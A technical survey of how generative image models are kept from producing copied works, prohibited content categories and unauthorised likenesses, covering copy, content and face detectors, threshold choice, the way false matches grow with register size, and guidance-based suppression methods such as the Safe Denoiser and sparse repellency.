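# Different Safeguards for Copied Works, Harmful Content Categories and Personal Likeness in Generative AI

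## Three ways to define a prohibited output

Generative models produce new images, text, video or speech after training on large collections of existing material. Companies that offer them try to prevent three kinds of output: reproductions of a particular work, such as a photograph or article; kinds of content that the company or the law forbids; and depictions of real people who never agreed to them. Engineers use much the same methods against all three, filtering the training data, altering the model, or checking what it produces. How well a single method can work for all three depends on what each prohibition covers, and the prohibitions differ more than one might expect from the shared methods.

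An output can be prohibited because it copies a particular work, depicts a particular person or belongs to a forbidden category of content. If a user asks an image model for a picture of an actor and the model returns a near-duplicate of a published portrait, the harm is item-level, and the photographer has the obvious complaint. If the model instead returns a new picture of the actor on a beach she has never visited, the harm is person-level, because the picture copies no photograph but uses her face without her permission. A picture of a massacre with invented victims copies no work and shows no real person, but its harm is category-level, because the operator of a service that forbids gore will want to block it whatever its source.

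Both pictures of the actor have real counterparts. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) prompted the image model Stable Diffusion with the name of a public figure, Ann Graham Lotz, and got an almost exact copy of a training photograph. When they asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, the model produced a recognisable picture of him that matched no training photograph. They counted only the Lotz picture as a case of memorization, a model's ability to reproduce a training example closely. They added that new, recognisable pictures of a person could still harm that person's privacy.

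One image can meet all three definitions. If a model reproduces a photographer's portrait of an actor almost exactly but adds a gaping wound across her face, the output nearly duplicates the photographer's work, shows the actor in a way she never agreed to, and breaks a rule against gore. An image can also meet none of the definitions and still be blocked by a crude filter for celebrity faces. For example, the actor might license a studio to generate new pictures of her for a film poster, and the model might produce one that resembles no existing photograph and contains no gore.

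### The three sets

Write *y* for an output. For a protected work *w*, a similarity score *s* and a threshold τ, the item set is

Item(*w*) = { *y* : *s*(*y*, *w*) ≥ τ }

*Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for making trained models stop producing certain outputs, uses the same form and takes the highest score when there are several protected works. Nasr and colleagues instead use distance, so an output counts as a copy if its distance from the original is at or below a threshold. They measure distance as the square root of the average squared difference between corresponding pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Lotz replica was 0.031 from its original, while the four training images nearest to the generated Obama were each more than 0.3 away from it.

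The item set is bounded. *Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models* (2024) describes it as a sphere, with the training image *w* at the centre and the threshold as the surface. The sphere contains an enormous number of images that differ in their pixels, but they all look like *w*, and one reference copy is enough to test any of them. The set's exact shape depends on the score. Pixel distance misses copies that the model has shifted, scaled or cropped, so researchers usually prefer scores designed to tolerate such changes.

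The rights holder supplies *w* by identifying the work. The threshold τ is harder to set. US courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar" in their expression, and Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, conclude that no measure of similarity lets a program decide this comprehensively. Copying a colour scheme, for example, may matter for one work but not for another. τ therefore only approximates a legal judgment. An output can score above it and be lawful, for instance as a parody, or score below it and infringe.

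The category set needs a written policy in place of a reference work. Let π(*y*) be the list of classes to which the policy π assigns an output. Then

Category(*c*) = { *y* : *c* belongs to π(*y*) }

For the massacre, the relevant rule might come from *ShieldGemma 2* (Google's ShieldGemma Team, 2025), which describes a classifier that takes an image and a policy as input. Its default policy on violence bars content that "depicts shocking, sensational, or gratuitous violence", and the examples include extreme injury and the moment of death. No collection of pictures can cover everything this policy prohibits, because any scene that fits the wording counts, even if it is unlike anything in the training data. Feng and colleagues therefore call such a target an open set, and they advise treating membership as a matter of degree because concepts have vague boundaries.

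What counts as prohibited depends on who writes the policy. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) labelled 265 images under policies written for settings such as journalism, medical education and strict family protection. Of these, 262 were acceptable under some combination of policies and prohibited under another. They chose images near the boundaries, so the proportion does not apply to ordinary pictures. Three vision-language models first recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed real weapons or had a medical context, and a fixed rule then turned the facts into a verdict. The facts stayed the same when the verdict changed, so the disagreement came from the policies.

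Reviewers therefore need a fixed policy before they can classify an output by looking at it. Even then, the output may not be enough, because some policies refer to things outside it. The US test for obscenity, for example, depends on how an average person would judge the material by community standards and whether the work has serious artistic, political or scientific value. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) note in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that nobody can determine this from the image alone.

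For a person *p*, let *r* measure how recognisable *p* is in the output, let ρ be the threshold for recognition, and let *u* be the use that someone makes of the output:

Person(*p*) = { (*y*, *u*) : *r*(*y*, *p*) ≥ ρ, and *p* has not permitted *u* }

Each member of this set pairs an output with a use. This is awkward but unavoidable, because the same file can be acceptable in one use and harmful in another. If an actor licenses a poster and the same file then appears in an advertisement for diet pills, the two images are identical, but only the advertisement wrongs her. No detector that examines only the file can tell them apart. Feng and colleagues define an identity target by a recognition score alone, which suits a request to remove a person from a model altogether but covers only half of a person-level harm, because it ignores use. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual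 AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* likewise states that automated classifiers alone cannot resolve harms of impersonation and intimate imagery, because these depend on context.

The person set is somewhere between a sphere and an open category in size. It centres on one person, but she can be recognised at any age, in any costume or setting, and by her voice as well as her face. She partly defines the set by granting or refusing permission, but it is less clear who sets the threshold for recognition. Mai and colleagues find that existing guidance on intimate images does not specify how closely an output must resemble a person for her to count as identifiable, or which features may identify her. Legislators can also narrow the set. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a bill introduced that May, would count a version of a real photograph as a "digital replica"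 only if it materially alters the fundamental character of the person's appearance. Under that wording, an unaltered near-copy of the portrait would concern only the photographer, while the version with the wound would also concern the actor.

The item set has no clause about permission, although photographers grant licences too, because a service loses little by blocking every near-copy of the portrait. Anyone with a licence can use the portrait itself. Blocking every picture of the actor, however, would rule out the poster, news illustration and satire.

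Different kinds of sexual imagery call for different definitions. Mai and colleagues explain that an intimate image of an adult is non-consensual only if the adult is real, is identifiable and has not consented. Prohibiting such images therefore requires a person-level test. Child sexual abuse material is treated as a content category because it is never consensual and some legal definitions cover wholly synthetic depictions with no real child in them.

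### How a model arrives at an output

Most of the image safeguards that researchers have studied act on diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in steps. In training, a program takes a clean image *x*₀, picks a noise level *t* at random and mixes in noise ε:

*x*ₜ = √ᾱₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1, where the image is almost intact, to nearly 0, where only noise remains. A neural network receives the noisy image and the noise level and predicts ε. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the squared error of that prediction.

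To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise and the program subtracts a portion of it. In the standard procedure, the program also adds a little fresh noise before the next step. After enough steps, an image remains. Stable Diffusion runs these steps on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands at the end. Different starting noise normally produces a different picture, but a memorized portrait tends to reappear from many different samples of noise.

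The network also receives an embedding of the prompt, which specifies what to draw. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text or an image, such that similar inputs get lists pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of how closely two lists align is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Embeddings also reduce the computation needed for comparison. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and Nasr and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, to reduce each image to 512 numbers.

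What counts as similar depends on how the embedding network was trained. A network trained to find copies should place the portrait close to a cropped version of itself and far from the beach picture, while one trained to recognise faces should place the portrait and the beach picture close together. Neither network is much use for deciding whether the depiction of the massacre is gratuitous.

The prompt alone often steers the image too weakly, so most systems strengthen it with classifier-free guidance. The same network makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and the program combines them:

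ε(guided) = ε(no prompt) + λ × (ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt))

With λ = 0 the prompt has no effect, and with λ = 1 the result is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Larger values are meant to overshoot that prediction. For example, if the network predicts 0.2 for some value without the prompt and 0.3 with it, λ = 7 gives 0.9. Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, interpret the difference between the two predictions as a learned direction towards whatever the prompt describes, and λ as the length of the step. They also say that when the step is too long, fine detail washes out and guidance towards one attribute disrupts others.

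A program can take such a step away from something as well as towards it. Harm-agnostic suppression uses these steps to steer a model away from whatever examples or descriptions it is given, with the same procedure for every type of harm. An example image can fully represent the portrait and partly represent a category, but it cannot show that a licence is missing.

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The program then picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

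### Where a safeguard can sit

Developers can intervene earlier by removing material from the training data. In a review of such methods, *AEGIS* (2026) points out that filtering depends on how well detectors find the material, and that developers who filter after training must retrain the model from scratch. Restricting the training data also does not guarantee that a model will avoid unwanted outputs. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on images under Creative Commons licences. It can still draw Mickey Mouse because the training set includes people's own photographs in which the character appears.

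A developer can instead change the weights of a finished model. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two targets for such a change, using a car as the example. Data-point unlearning should stop the model from reproducing one memorized photograph of a car but leave it able to draw cars, while concept erasure aims to remove cars altogether. Later users can alter the weights again. Mai and colleagues cite a study that found public hosting sites held 35,000 small add-on files capable of producing non-consensual images of individuals.

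Safeguards during sampling leave the weights unchanged and adjust the steps from noise to image, for example through guidance. They need no retraining, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch them off. The same weakness affects checks on inputs and outputs, where a service screens the prompt, adds standing instructions, or runs a classifier on the finished image before the user receives it. Bogen and colleagues point out that an output check can withhold pictures of Spiderman only if some part of the system can recognise him.

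The last place is the platform where people share the result. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. By then others may have seen the image. But the actor herself can tell the platform that she didn't give permission, which no earlier check could determine from the image.

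## How detectors recognise a copy, a category and a person

A detector scores an output and compares the score with a threshold. For a work or a person, the score usually measures how similar the output is to a reference. For a harmful content category, the score comes from a model trained on labelled examples or given a written policy.

### Matching copies

The simplest way to find a copy is to compute a hash, a short string of bits derived from a file, and look it up in a list. A cryptographic hash matches only if two files are identical, so saving an image again at slightly lower quality is enough to avoid a match. A perceptual hash is meant to change little when the picture changes little. In one common version, pHash, a program shrinks the image to a small grey square, separates it into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark, and discards the fine ones. Each of 64 bits then records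 whether one coarse pattern is stronger or weaker than the median. To compare two images, the program counts the bits that differ and declares a match if the count is at or below a threshold, say 10.

Online platforms use lists of such hashes to detect child sexual abuse material. Analysts confirm that an image is illegal, compute its hash and share the hash with companies, which can then block the image without keeping a copy of it. This works well because people recirculate the same images. But the list cannot contain an image that no analyst has seen, so it cannot catch newly generated ones. To find those, a company needs a classifier, which assesses what an image shows. A classifier's mistakes are harder to check because there is no confirmed original to compare with the image.

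Perceptual hashes also miss some altered copies of images on the list. *MONET* (2026), which documents a large dataset for training image models, reports that horizontal flips, large crops, shifts in colour and tone, added watermarks and replaced backgrounds can all prevent a match. The dataset's builders first removed duplicates with pHash, then ran a second detector, SSCD, which removed another 5.22 million images. That count is a rough indication of how many copies pHash missed, but it can't be used as a miss rate because SSCD also makes false matches and misses some copies.

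SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection) is the usual source of the copy-detection score for images. Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues built it at Meta for content moderation and described it in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022). During training, a program alters each image in several ways, including blending it with other images, and adjusts a network so that versions of the same original get similar embeddings and different originals get dissimilar ones. Another term in the training objective spreads the embeddings out, so that even unrelated pictures that look rather alike end up some distance apart. On DISC2021, a public copy-detection test, SSCD beat SimCLR, an earlier network trained by a related method, by 48 percentage points.

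To check an output, a program computes its SSCD embedding, a list of 512 numbers in the version used for *MONET*, and finds the nearest embeddings in a database of protected works. The score is the cosine similarity to the nearest one. *Relational Self-supervised Distillation with Compact Descriptors for Image Copy Detection* (2024) points out that this search becomes slow when the database is very large, and proposes a smaller network with shorter embeddings to speed it up.

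To detect copied text, a program can split an output and a protected work into tokens and measure the longest run of consecutive tokens they share. With a sorted index of every passage in a collection, the program doesn't have to reread each work. A person can easily verify the result, but a small edit can change it greatly. If a model reproduces 100 words of an article but changes the fifty-first, the longest shared passage falls from 100 words to 50, and a close paraphrase may share no long passage. Very short passages match by accident because unrelated articles contain the same proverbs, job titles and standard legal phrases.

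### Classifying content

NudeNet, the detector that researchers most often use to count nude images, labels the body parts it finds in a picture, such as an exposed belly, and gives each label a confidence between 0 and 1. The user decides which labels count as nudity and how high the confidence must be. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) counts an image as nude if NudeNet finds any of nine labels, with a confidence threshold of 0.6. The nine include exposed feet, armpits, bellies and male chests, so the picture of the actor on the beach could count as nude because she is barefoot.

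Q16 covers a wider range of content. It is named after the question about offensive material, number 16, in an earlier version of a standard form for documenting datasets. Its developers used images rated by people to learn two CLIP embeddings, one for acceptable images and one for inappropriate ones. A new image gets the label whose embedding is closer to its own. Q16 can therefore flag the massacre as well as nudity, but it does not identify which rule an image breaks.

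Changing how either detector defines a category requires choosing new labels or retraining. A vision-language judge, a language model that also accepts images, avoids this by taking the policy as text, as ShieldGemma 2 does. The system converts the picture into a series of embeddings, combines them with the text of the policy and a question about whether the picture complies, and computes probabilities for the answer. A program can use the most probable answer directly or compare the probability of "yes" with a threshold. The operator can permit gore in news photographs by rewriting a sentence of the policy. The judge may still misapply that sentence, especially if it contains a vague word such as "gratuitous".

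In *ASCG*, Kil, Park and colleagues (2026) compared NudeNet with a judge of this kind, Qwen3-VL, on images from Stable Diffusion. They found that NudeNet flagged people in swimwear and sports clothes as nude. It also passed images that had collapsed into noise, because they contained no recognisable body. Their judge classed images as safe, partial nudity, full nudity or not relevant, which includes collapsed images.

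NudeNet and Qwen3-VL gave very different results for the same safeguards. On a set of adversarial prompts called Ring-A-Bell, NudeNet flagged 68% of the original model's images and only 11% after a concept-erasure method, RECE, had changed the weights. Qwen3-VL found no full nudity after the change, but it classed 46% of the images as "not relevant", so much of the apparent safety came from broken images. On another set, UnlearnDiff, NudeNet flagged 70% of images made with the guidance method that Kil and colleagues propose, slightly more than the 64% it flagged with no safeguard. The same method cut full nudity from 43% to 10% when Qwen3-VL classified the images.

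Kil and colleagues prefer the second account, which also favours their method. Their success rate counts partial nudity as acceptable, and partial nudity rose from 34% to 48% under the method. An operator with a stricter policy would count partial nudity as a failure and find a much smaller improvement, with failures falling from 77% to 58%. The judge removes some of NudeNet's obvious mistakes, but someone still has to decide how much nudity to allow.

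### Recognising a person

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides face recognition into three steps. A program first detects a face and aligns it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network then reduces the face to an embedding. Finally, the program compares this embedding with one from another photograph and calculates a similarity score. If the score reaches the threshold, the program treats the two faces as belonging to the same person.

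Speaker matching works in much the same way. A program cuts a recording into short slices and measures how much energy each contains at different frequencies. A network trained on many speakers then reduces the whole clip to one embedding. Two clips of the actor should have similar embeddings even if she says different words. A very short or noisy clip gives the network less information about the voice.

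In one-to-one verification, the system compares a face with a single reference, as a phone does before unlocking for its owner. A studio could use this to test whether a generated picture resembles the actor it has licensed. In a one-to-many search, the system compares the face with everyone in a register, such as a list of people who have refused to be depicted. Grother distinguishes two ways to use the results. An investigator can set the threshold at zero and examine each of the highest-scoring candidates. An automatic system acts without review, so it needs a threshold high enough to exclude most false matches. NIST's guidance on searches gives aircraft boarding as an example of automatic use. A service that blocks pictures as soon as it generates them would be another.

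Research on erasing celebrities from image models often relies on a different kind of tool, the GIPHY Celebrity Detector. GIPHY (2019), which hosts short animated images, stated at release that the detector could tell apart more than 2,300 celebrities with 98% accuracy. The company chose the celebrities who were most popular on its site. According to VentureBeat, one network finds the faces, a second assigns celebrity names to them, and a final step groups similar faces across frames and combines the predictions for each group.

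The list of names is part of the trained network. If the actor is not on it, the detector can only assign probabilities to other people, and low scores for everyone could mean either that the person is not on the list or that the picture is bad. A register of embeddings is easier to extend, because the operator can add a person by computing one embedding from her photograph, without training anything.

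A low score is ambiguous even for someone on the detector's list. Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, used the detector to test whether Stable Diffusion had stopped drawing Brad Pitt. They averaged the probability of his name over the images in which the detector found a face, and separately reported how many images had no face. The original model scored 0.61, with no face in 10% of its images. An erasure method called ESD-x reduced the score to 0.02, but 35% of its images had no face. Another method, SLD, scored even lower, which Heng and Soh suspect was because it distorted the faces. They thought perhaps one of the five highest-scoring pictures from their own method could pass for Pitt, so the detector had evidently found some resemblance that a human viewer would not.

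### Choosing a threshold

A similarity score does not determine the threshold above which an image counts as a copy, so researchers have to choose one. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Memories*, count a generated image as memorized if its SSCD score exceeds 0.5, while other researchers use 0.7. If a safeguard lowers the score of a near-copy of a portrait from 0.8 to 0.6, it succeeds under the 0.7 threshold but fails under the 0.5 threshold. Papers that use different thresholds can therefore report different memorization rates for the same images.

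A threshold of 0.5 catches more altered copies than a threshold of 0.7, but also more coincidental matches. Some coincidences still pass the higher threshold. *MONET* shows false matches at scores of 0.91 and 0.92 between images that share a template. A high score can mean only that two pictures have the same layout, so a person may have to look at them to tell whether one copies the other.

NudeNet has the same problem. Heng and Soh used its default threshold of 0.6 and noted that this produced some false positives. Other researchers use 0.3, which flags everything that 0.6 does and more. The choice of labels also matters, since a study that counts armpits will report more nudity than one that counts only genitals, even at the same threshold. A fall in the unsafe-output rate is informative if the detector, labels and threshold stayed fixed. When papers made different choices, the differences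 between their rates may reflect only those choices. The same caution applies to benchmarks that combine several detectors.

The right threshold depends partly on what happens after a match. A false alarm wastes a few seconds if the service just generates another picture, but it can do serious harm if the service closes a customer's account or reports the customer to the police. Grother therefore describes the threshold as something a system's owner sets to carry out a policy.

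### How false alarms accumulate

The first example concerns a category. Suppose a service generates 1,000,000 images, of which 100 break its rule on gore. Its classifier detects 95% of true violations (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable images (its false-positive rate).

True alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95

False alarms: 0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000

Precision: 95 / (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Here about ten out of eleven alarms are wrong, although the classifier is right about almost every image it receives. Violations are so rare that even a small error rate on the other images produces more false alarms than correct ones. If researchers tested the same classifier on a set in which half the images were violations, its precision would be about 99.9%. An operator who bought it because of that figure would get a much larger share of false alarms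 than they expected.

The second illustrative example concerns a person. Let *f* be the false match rate for one comparison, and let *N* be the number of people in a register. If the person in the picture is not in the register and each comparison is independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

For *f* = 0.000001 and *N* = 100,000, this is about 9.5%. For a register of 1,000,000 people, it is about 63%. Grother notes that Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, its face-based phone lock. That rate is low for a phone that checks for one owner, but a service that generated a million pictures of unenrolled people and checked them against the register of 100,000 would wrongly match about 95,000 of them.

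The formula is a simplification. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of results from its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, cautions that some search algorithms do more than repeat one-to-one comparisons, and that their errors need separate measurement. But when a search consists of separate comparisons at a fixed threshold, each new enrolment adds another chance of a false match. To keep the overall false-match rate steady, the operator has to raise the threshold as the register grows, and the system then misses more of the people it is supposed to protect.

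The chance of a false match also rises as a list of works grows. If the 64 bits of a perceptual hash behaved like independent coin tosses, two unrelated images would differ in 10 or fewer bits about once in 100 million comparisons. Against a list of a million hashes, the chance of a false match would be about 1% for each image. False matches are more common with real pictures, because plain backgrounds and shared templates make unrelated hashes more alike. Text matching has a similar problem, because a larger collection contains more stock phrases that an output might share.

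A classifier for a single category, such as gore, makes one decision for each picture instead of checking it against a list. Its developers may add thousands of training examples, which can improve or worsen that decision but don't add comparisons. Errors accumulate if the operator adds more categories and blocks an image that fails any of them, but ten categories are far fewer than the actors or photographers who might ask for protection.

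### Measured error rates for faces

Face recognition has become very accurate on ordinary photographs. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. For several later photographs, including one in full profile, the portrait came back as the first result with a high score. Most or all of the algorithms failed on some other photographs. He lists very poor image quality, long-term ageing, childhood and injury as the main causes of the remaining errors.

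ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports a one-to-many test in which an NEC algorithm missed 0.15% of the people in the register. At the same threshold, 0.1% of searches for people not in the register returned a false match. The 0.1% rate is per search, so it already includes the effect of the register's size. Biometric Update reported in March 2026 that, in one-to-one comparisons of border photographs, an algorithm ranked 112th among more than 350 missed 1.08% of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million.

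These NIST figures are a poor guide to how often a likeness filter would fail, because they come from photographs of real people, many taken under controlled conditions. Grother expects search to succeed if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the register holds a photograph that is not too old, and the image is of adequate quality and has not been manipulated. A generated picture does not really meet the last condition, and it may show the actor from an odd angle, in costume or in the style of an oil painting. Turning the head away from the camera raises both kinds of error, and very low resolution can give two strangers a high score.

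Identical twins' faces are similar enough to score above the usual matching thresholds, so a generated picture of one twin will normally match the other too. If only one twin has given permission, the detector cannot determine whose likeness the picture shows.

Error rates also differ between demographic groups, and NIST found in a 2019 report that the differences were much larger for false matches than for missed matches. On a more recent page about demographic effects, NIST attributes missed matches largely to poor image quality, such as underexposed photos of dark skin. False match rates differ between groups even when the portraits are excellent, and one possible cause is a training set with too few faces from some groups.

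Grother gives figures for men aged 20 to 35, using one algorithm from the company Innovatrics. Its threshold was set for an overall false match rate of 0.00003, about one in 33,000. The rate was about one in 24,000 between two different men born in Poland and about one in 1,550 between two different men born in Ghana, more than fifteen times the Polish rate. According to Biometric Update, Innovatrics is among the developers of the most accurate algorithms, so high overall accuracy has not removed the gap.

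A search magnifies these differences if the register contains many people from the affected group. By the formula above, a search against 1,000 other men would produce a false match about 4% of the time at the Polish rate and about 48% of the time at the Ghanaian rate. A likeness filter using this threshold would wrongly block far more pictures of Ghanaian men. Raising the threshold for everyone would reduce those errors, but the filter would miss more unauthorised pictures of people in the register.

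## One suppression method for all three

Copied works, harmful content and personal likenesses need quite different detectors, but a single method could suppress all three during sampling. In *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose the Safe Denoiser for unsafe images, copyrighted works and the data of people who wish to be forgotten. The operator supplies example images, called a negation set, and the program steers each sampling step away from them without changing the model's weights. To switch from suppressing gore to suppressing a photographer's portrait, the operator swaps the example images.

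### The exact correction

A diffusion network predicts noise, but a prediction of the noise also implies a prediction of the finished image. If ε̂ is the predicted noise, rearranging the mixing formula gives the predicted image *D*:

*D* = (*x*ₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

In a well-trained model, *D* is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy image *x*ₜ, weighted by how likely each one is to be the source. Near the start of sampling, almost any image could be the source, so *D* is blurry. It sharpens as the noise falls and fewer candidates remain.

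Now suppose that every image is either safe or unsafe. Let *S* be the average of the safe candidates alone, *U* the average of the unsafe ones, and *q* the probability that the clean image behind *x*ₜ is unsafe. The ordinary prediction is a mixture:

*D* = (1 − *q*) · *S* + *q* · *U*

Solving for *S* gives the theorem behind the Safe Denoiser:

*S* = *D* + [*q* / (1 − *q*)] · (*D* − *U*)

The safe prediction equals the ordinary prediction plus a weight times the difference between the ordinary and unsafe predictions. Kim and colleagues write the weight as a ratio of two densities, which equals the odds that the image is unsafe. It is 0 when *q* is 0, 1 when *q* is one half, and 99 when *q* is 0.99. The formula resembles classifier-free guidance, except that the noisy image, rather than the user, determines the weight.

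For example, suppose a model's data consist of two points on a line, a safe one at +1 and an unsafe one at −1, and the current noise makes the unsafe point 75% likely.

Ordinary prediction: 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5

Exact weight: 0.75 / 0.25 = 3

Corrected prediction: −0.5 + 3 × (−0.5 + 1) = +1

The correction lands on the safe point. With a weight of 1, it would reach only 0, halfway between the two points, and with a weight of 6, it would overshoot to +2.5. Kim and colleagues found much the same in a two-dimensional simulation. At half the exact weight, some samples still fell in the unsafe region. At the exact weight, the samples stayed out of that region and covered the whole safe area. At double the weight, they also missed safe points close to unsafe ones.

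### Working from examples

For a real model, nobody knows *U* or *q*. Kim and colleagues estimate *U* as a weighted average of the reference images in the negation set. An image gets a large weight if adding noise to it could easily have produced *x*ₜ, and the weights sum to one. The estimate is close to a single reference if that one fits *x*ₜ far better than the rest, and a blend of them all if they fit equally well.

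The odds are harder to estimate because their denominator depends on how close *x*ₜ is to the safe images. Computing it would require comparing *x*ₜ with nearly all the training data at every step, and modern image models train on billions of images. Kim and colleagues drop the denominator and instead use the average closeness of *x*ₜ to the negation set, multiplied by a constant η that they tune by hand.

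This makes the method fast but loses information. Suppose two noisy images are equally close to a nude reference, but one could just as easily turn into an acceptable picture of a swimmer. The exact weight would be lower for that image because it has a more plausible safe explanation, whereas the practical weight is the same for both.

In October 2026, Takagi and Sugiyama argued more broadly in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that, with such approximations, the program no longer samples from any distribution that one can write down, and extra computation does not reduce the error. Their method generates many images in parallel and trains a small classifier while doing so to estimate *q*. It then discards images that look likely to be unsafe and duplicates others. They prove that the result approaches a stated target as the numbers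 of parallel images and references grow. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, adding this procedure to the Safe Denoiser gave better image quality for the same success in avoiding aeroplanes.

The Safe Denoiser can also run on top of safeguards that work from text. SAFREE finds words in the prompt that are close to a list of unsafe concepts and shifts their embeddings away from those concepts. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaves the prompt alone and adds a second guidance term that steers away from a written description of unsafe content:

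guided = *D*(no prompt) + λ × (*D*(prompt) − *D*(no prompt)) − μ × (*D*(unsafe text) − *D*(no prompt))

The program recalculates μ at each step from the difference between the prediction for the prompt and the prediction for the unsafe text. To combine either method with the Safe Denoiser, the program replaces the first term, *D*(no prompt), with the estimate of *S*.

The procedure is the same for every harm, but its settings differ. In the nudity tests, Kim and colleagues set η to 0.33 with SAFREE and 0.03 with SLD. To suppress the memorized photograph of Ann Graham Lotz, they raised η to 0.69 and measured closeness over a much wider range. An operator who swaps the negation set may therefore have to retune the method.

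### Sparse repellency

Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues proposed a simpler rule, sparse repellency or SPELL, in *Shielded Diffusion* (2024). They draw a shield of radius *r* around each protected image. If the predicted image *D* is at a distance *d* from a protected image, the program pushes it directly away by

α × max(*r* − *d*, 0)

The push is zero outside the shield, so most steps need no correction, which is why the method is called "sparse". If *r* is 10, *d* is 7 and the strength α is 1, the program moves the prediction by 3, to the edge of the shield. When several shields overlap, it adds the pushes together.

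SPELL's shield is a sphere around one work, like the item set. Its distance measure can miss mirrored or cropped copies, as pixel distance can. The operator could add altered copies to the protected images, since SPELL can handle a long list. *Shielded Diffusion* reports an experiment that generated new pictures while shielding all 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

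### One potential for both methods

Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, derive both methods from one formula. Two of them had also worked on the Safe Denoiser. They define a potential, a function that assigns a height to every possible image, with a dip around each image in the negation set:

*E*(*D*) = constant − (2/*N*) × Σ exp(−*d*ₙ² / 2σ²)

Here *N* is the number of references, *d*ₙ is the distance from the predicted image to reference *n*, and σ controls the width of each dip. This potential is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (a measure of how much two collections differ) between the predicted image and the negation set. The program moves the prediction uphill, away from the dips.

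The steepest uphill direction points toward *D*, away from the weighted average of the references, and the slope is proportional to the average closeness. The practical Safe Denoiser uses the same direction and weight, so the two corrections differ only by a constant factor.

The match with SPELL is looser. Kim, Kim and Park show that, for a single reference, one can choose σ so that the two pushes are equal at one chosen distance, provided that one also cuts the smooth push off at the radius. At other distances they can differ a lot. With σ = 1, *r* = 2 and both strengths set to 1, the pushes are:

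| Distance from the reference | SPELL | Smooth potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.07 |

The difference at short distances matters for copies. When the prediction is almost identical to the protected image, SPELL pushes hardest and the smooth potential hardly pushes. The exact theorem avoids this problem because the odds become enormous as the prediction approaches the unsafe image, but the practical weight has an upper limit. If a model has memorized the portrait and already predicts it almost perfectly, the smooth push may come too late.

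### Why early guidance works better

Kim and colleagues had already restricted the Safe Denoiser to the highest 22% of noise levels in their text-to-image tests. They reasoned that the early steps fix a picture's overall structure, and that a blend of unsafe images would act as noise when the model fills in the detail.

*Safety-Guided Flow* adds a mathematical argument for intervening early, taken from robot planning, where engineers use it to keep robots away from obstacles. Suppose sampling is heading for an unsafe image, and let the depth be the distance to the edge of the unsafe region. In the worst case the argument allows, the ordinary model increases the depth in proportion to its current value. Suppose the depth is 1 and would double over the remaining steps. An immediate push of 1 reduces it to 0, where it stays. If the program waits until the end, the depth has reached 2, and the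 same push leaves it at 1.

Kim, Kim and Park assume that the guidance points out of the unsafe region near its edge, and they acknowledge this assumption as a limitation. To justify switching the guidance off later, they also assume that the ordinary model will not move a safe image back into the unsafe region. They support the conclusion with experiments on nudity prompts. Unsafe-output rates were lowest when guidance covered only the first one or two fifths of sampling, and they rose when the same amount of guidance was spread over a longer period. Moving a short window to later steps also made the results worse.

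These timing experiments concern nudity, which depends largely on a picture's overall layout. A person's identity may emerge later in sampling, so the best window for suppressing nudity could end too soon to suppress a face.

### Signed Rectified Flow

In July 2026, Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, extended the idea to rectified flow models, which learn a velocity that carries noise towards data. They start from a distribution to promote, π⁺, and one to avoid, π⁻, and define the target

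(1 + α) · π⁺ − α · π⁻

This can be negative where π⁻ dominates, so it is not a true probability distribution. Liao and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a program that follows the corresponding velocity from random noise almost never enters the negative regions. The velocity has a familiar form:

*v* = *v*⁺ + weight × (*v*⁺ − *v*⁻), where weight = α*R* / (1 + α − α*R*)

*R* is the density to avoid divided by the density to promote, both evaluated at the current noisy image. The Safe Denoiser's theorem is the special case where π⁺ is all the data, π⁻ is the unsafe part, and α is the ratio of unsafe to safe images overall. If the two points in the earlier example are equally common, then α = 1 and *R* = 1.5, so the weight is 1.5 / (2 − 1.5) = 3, as before.

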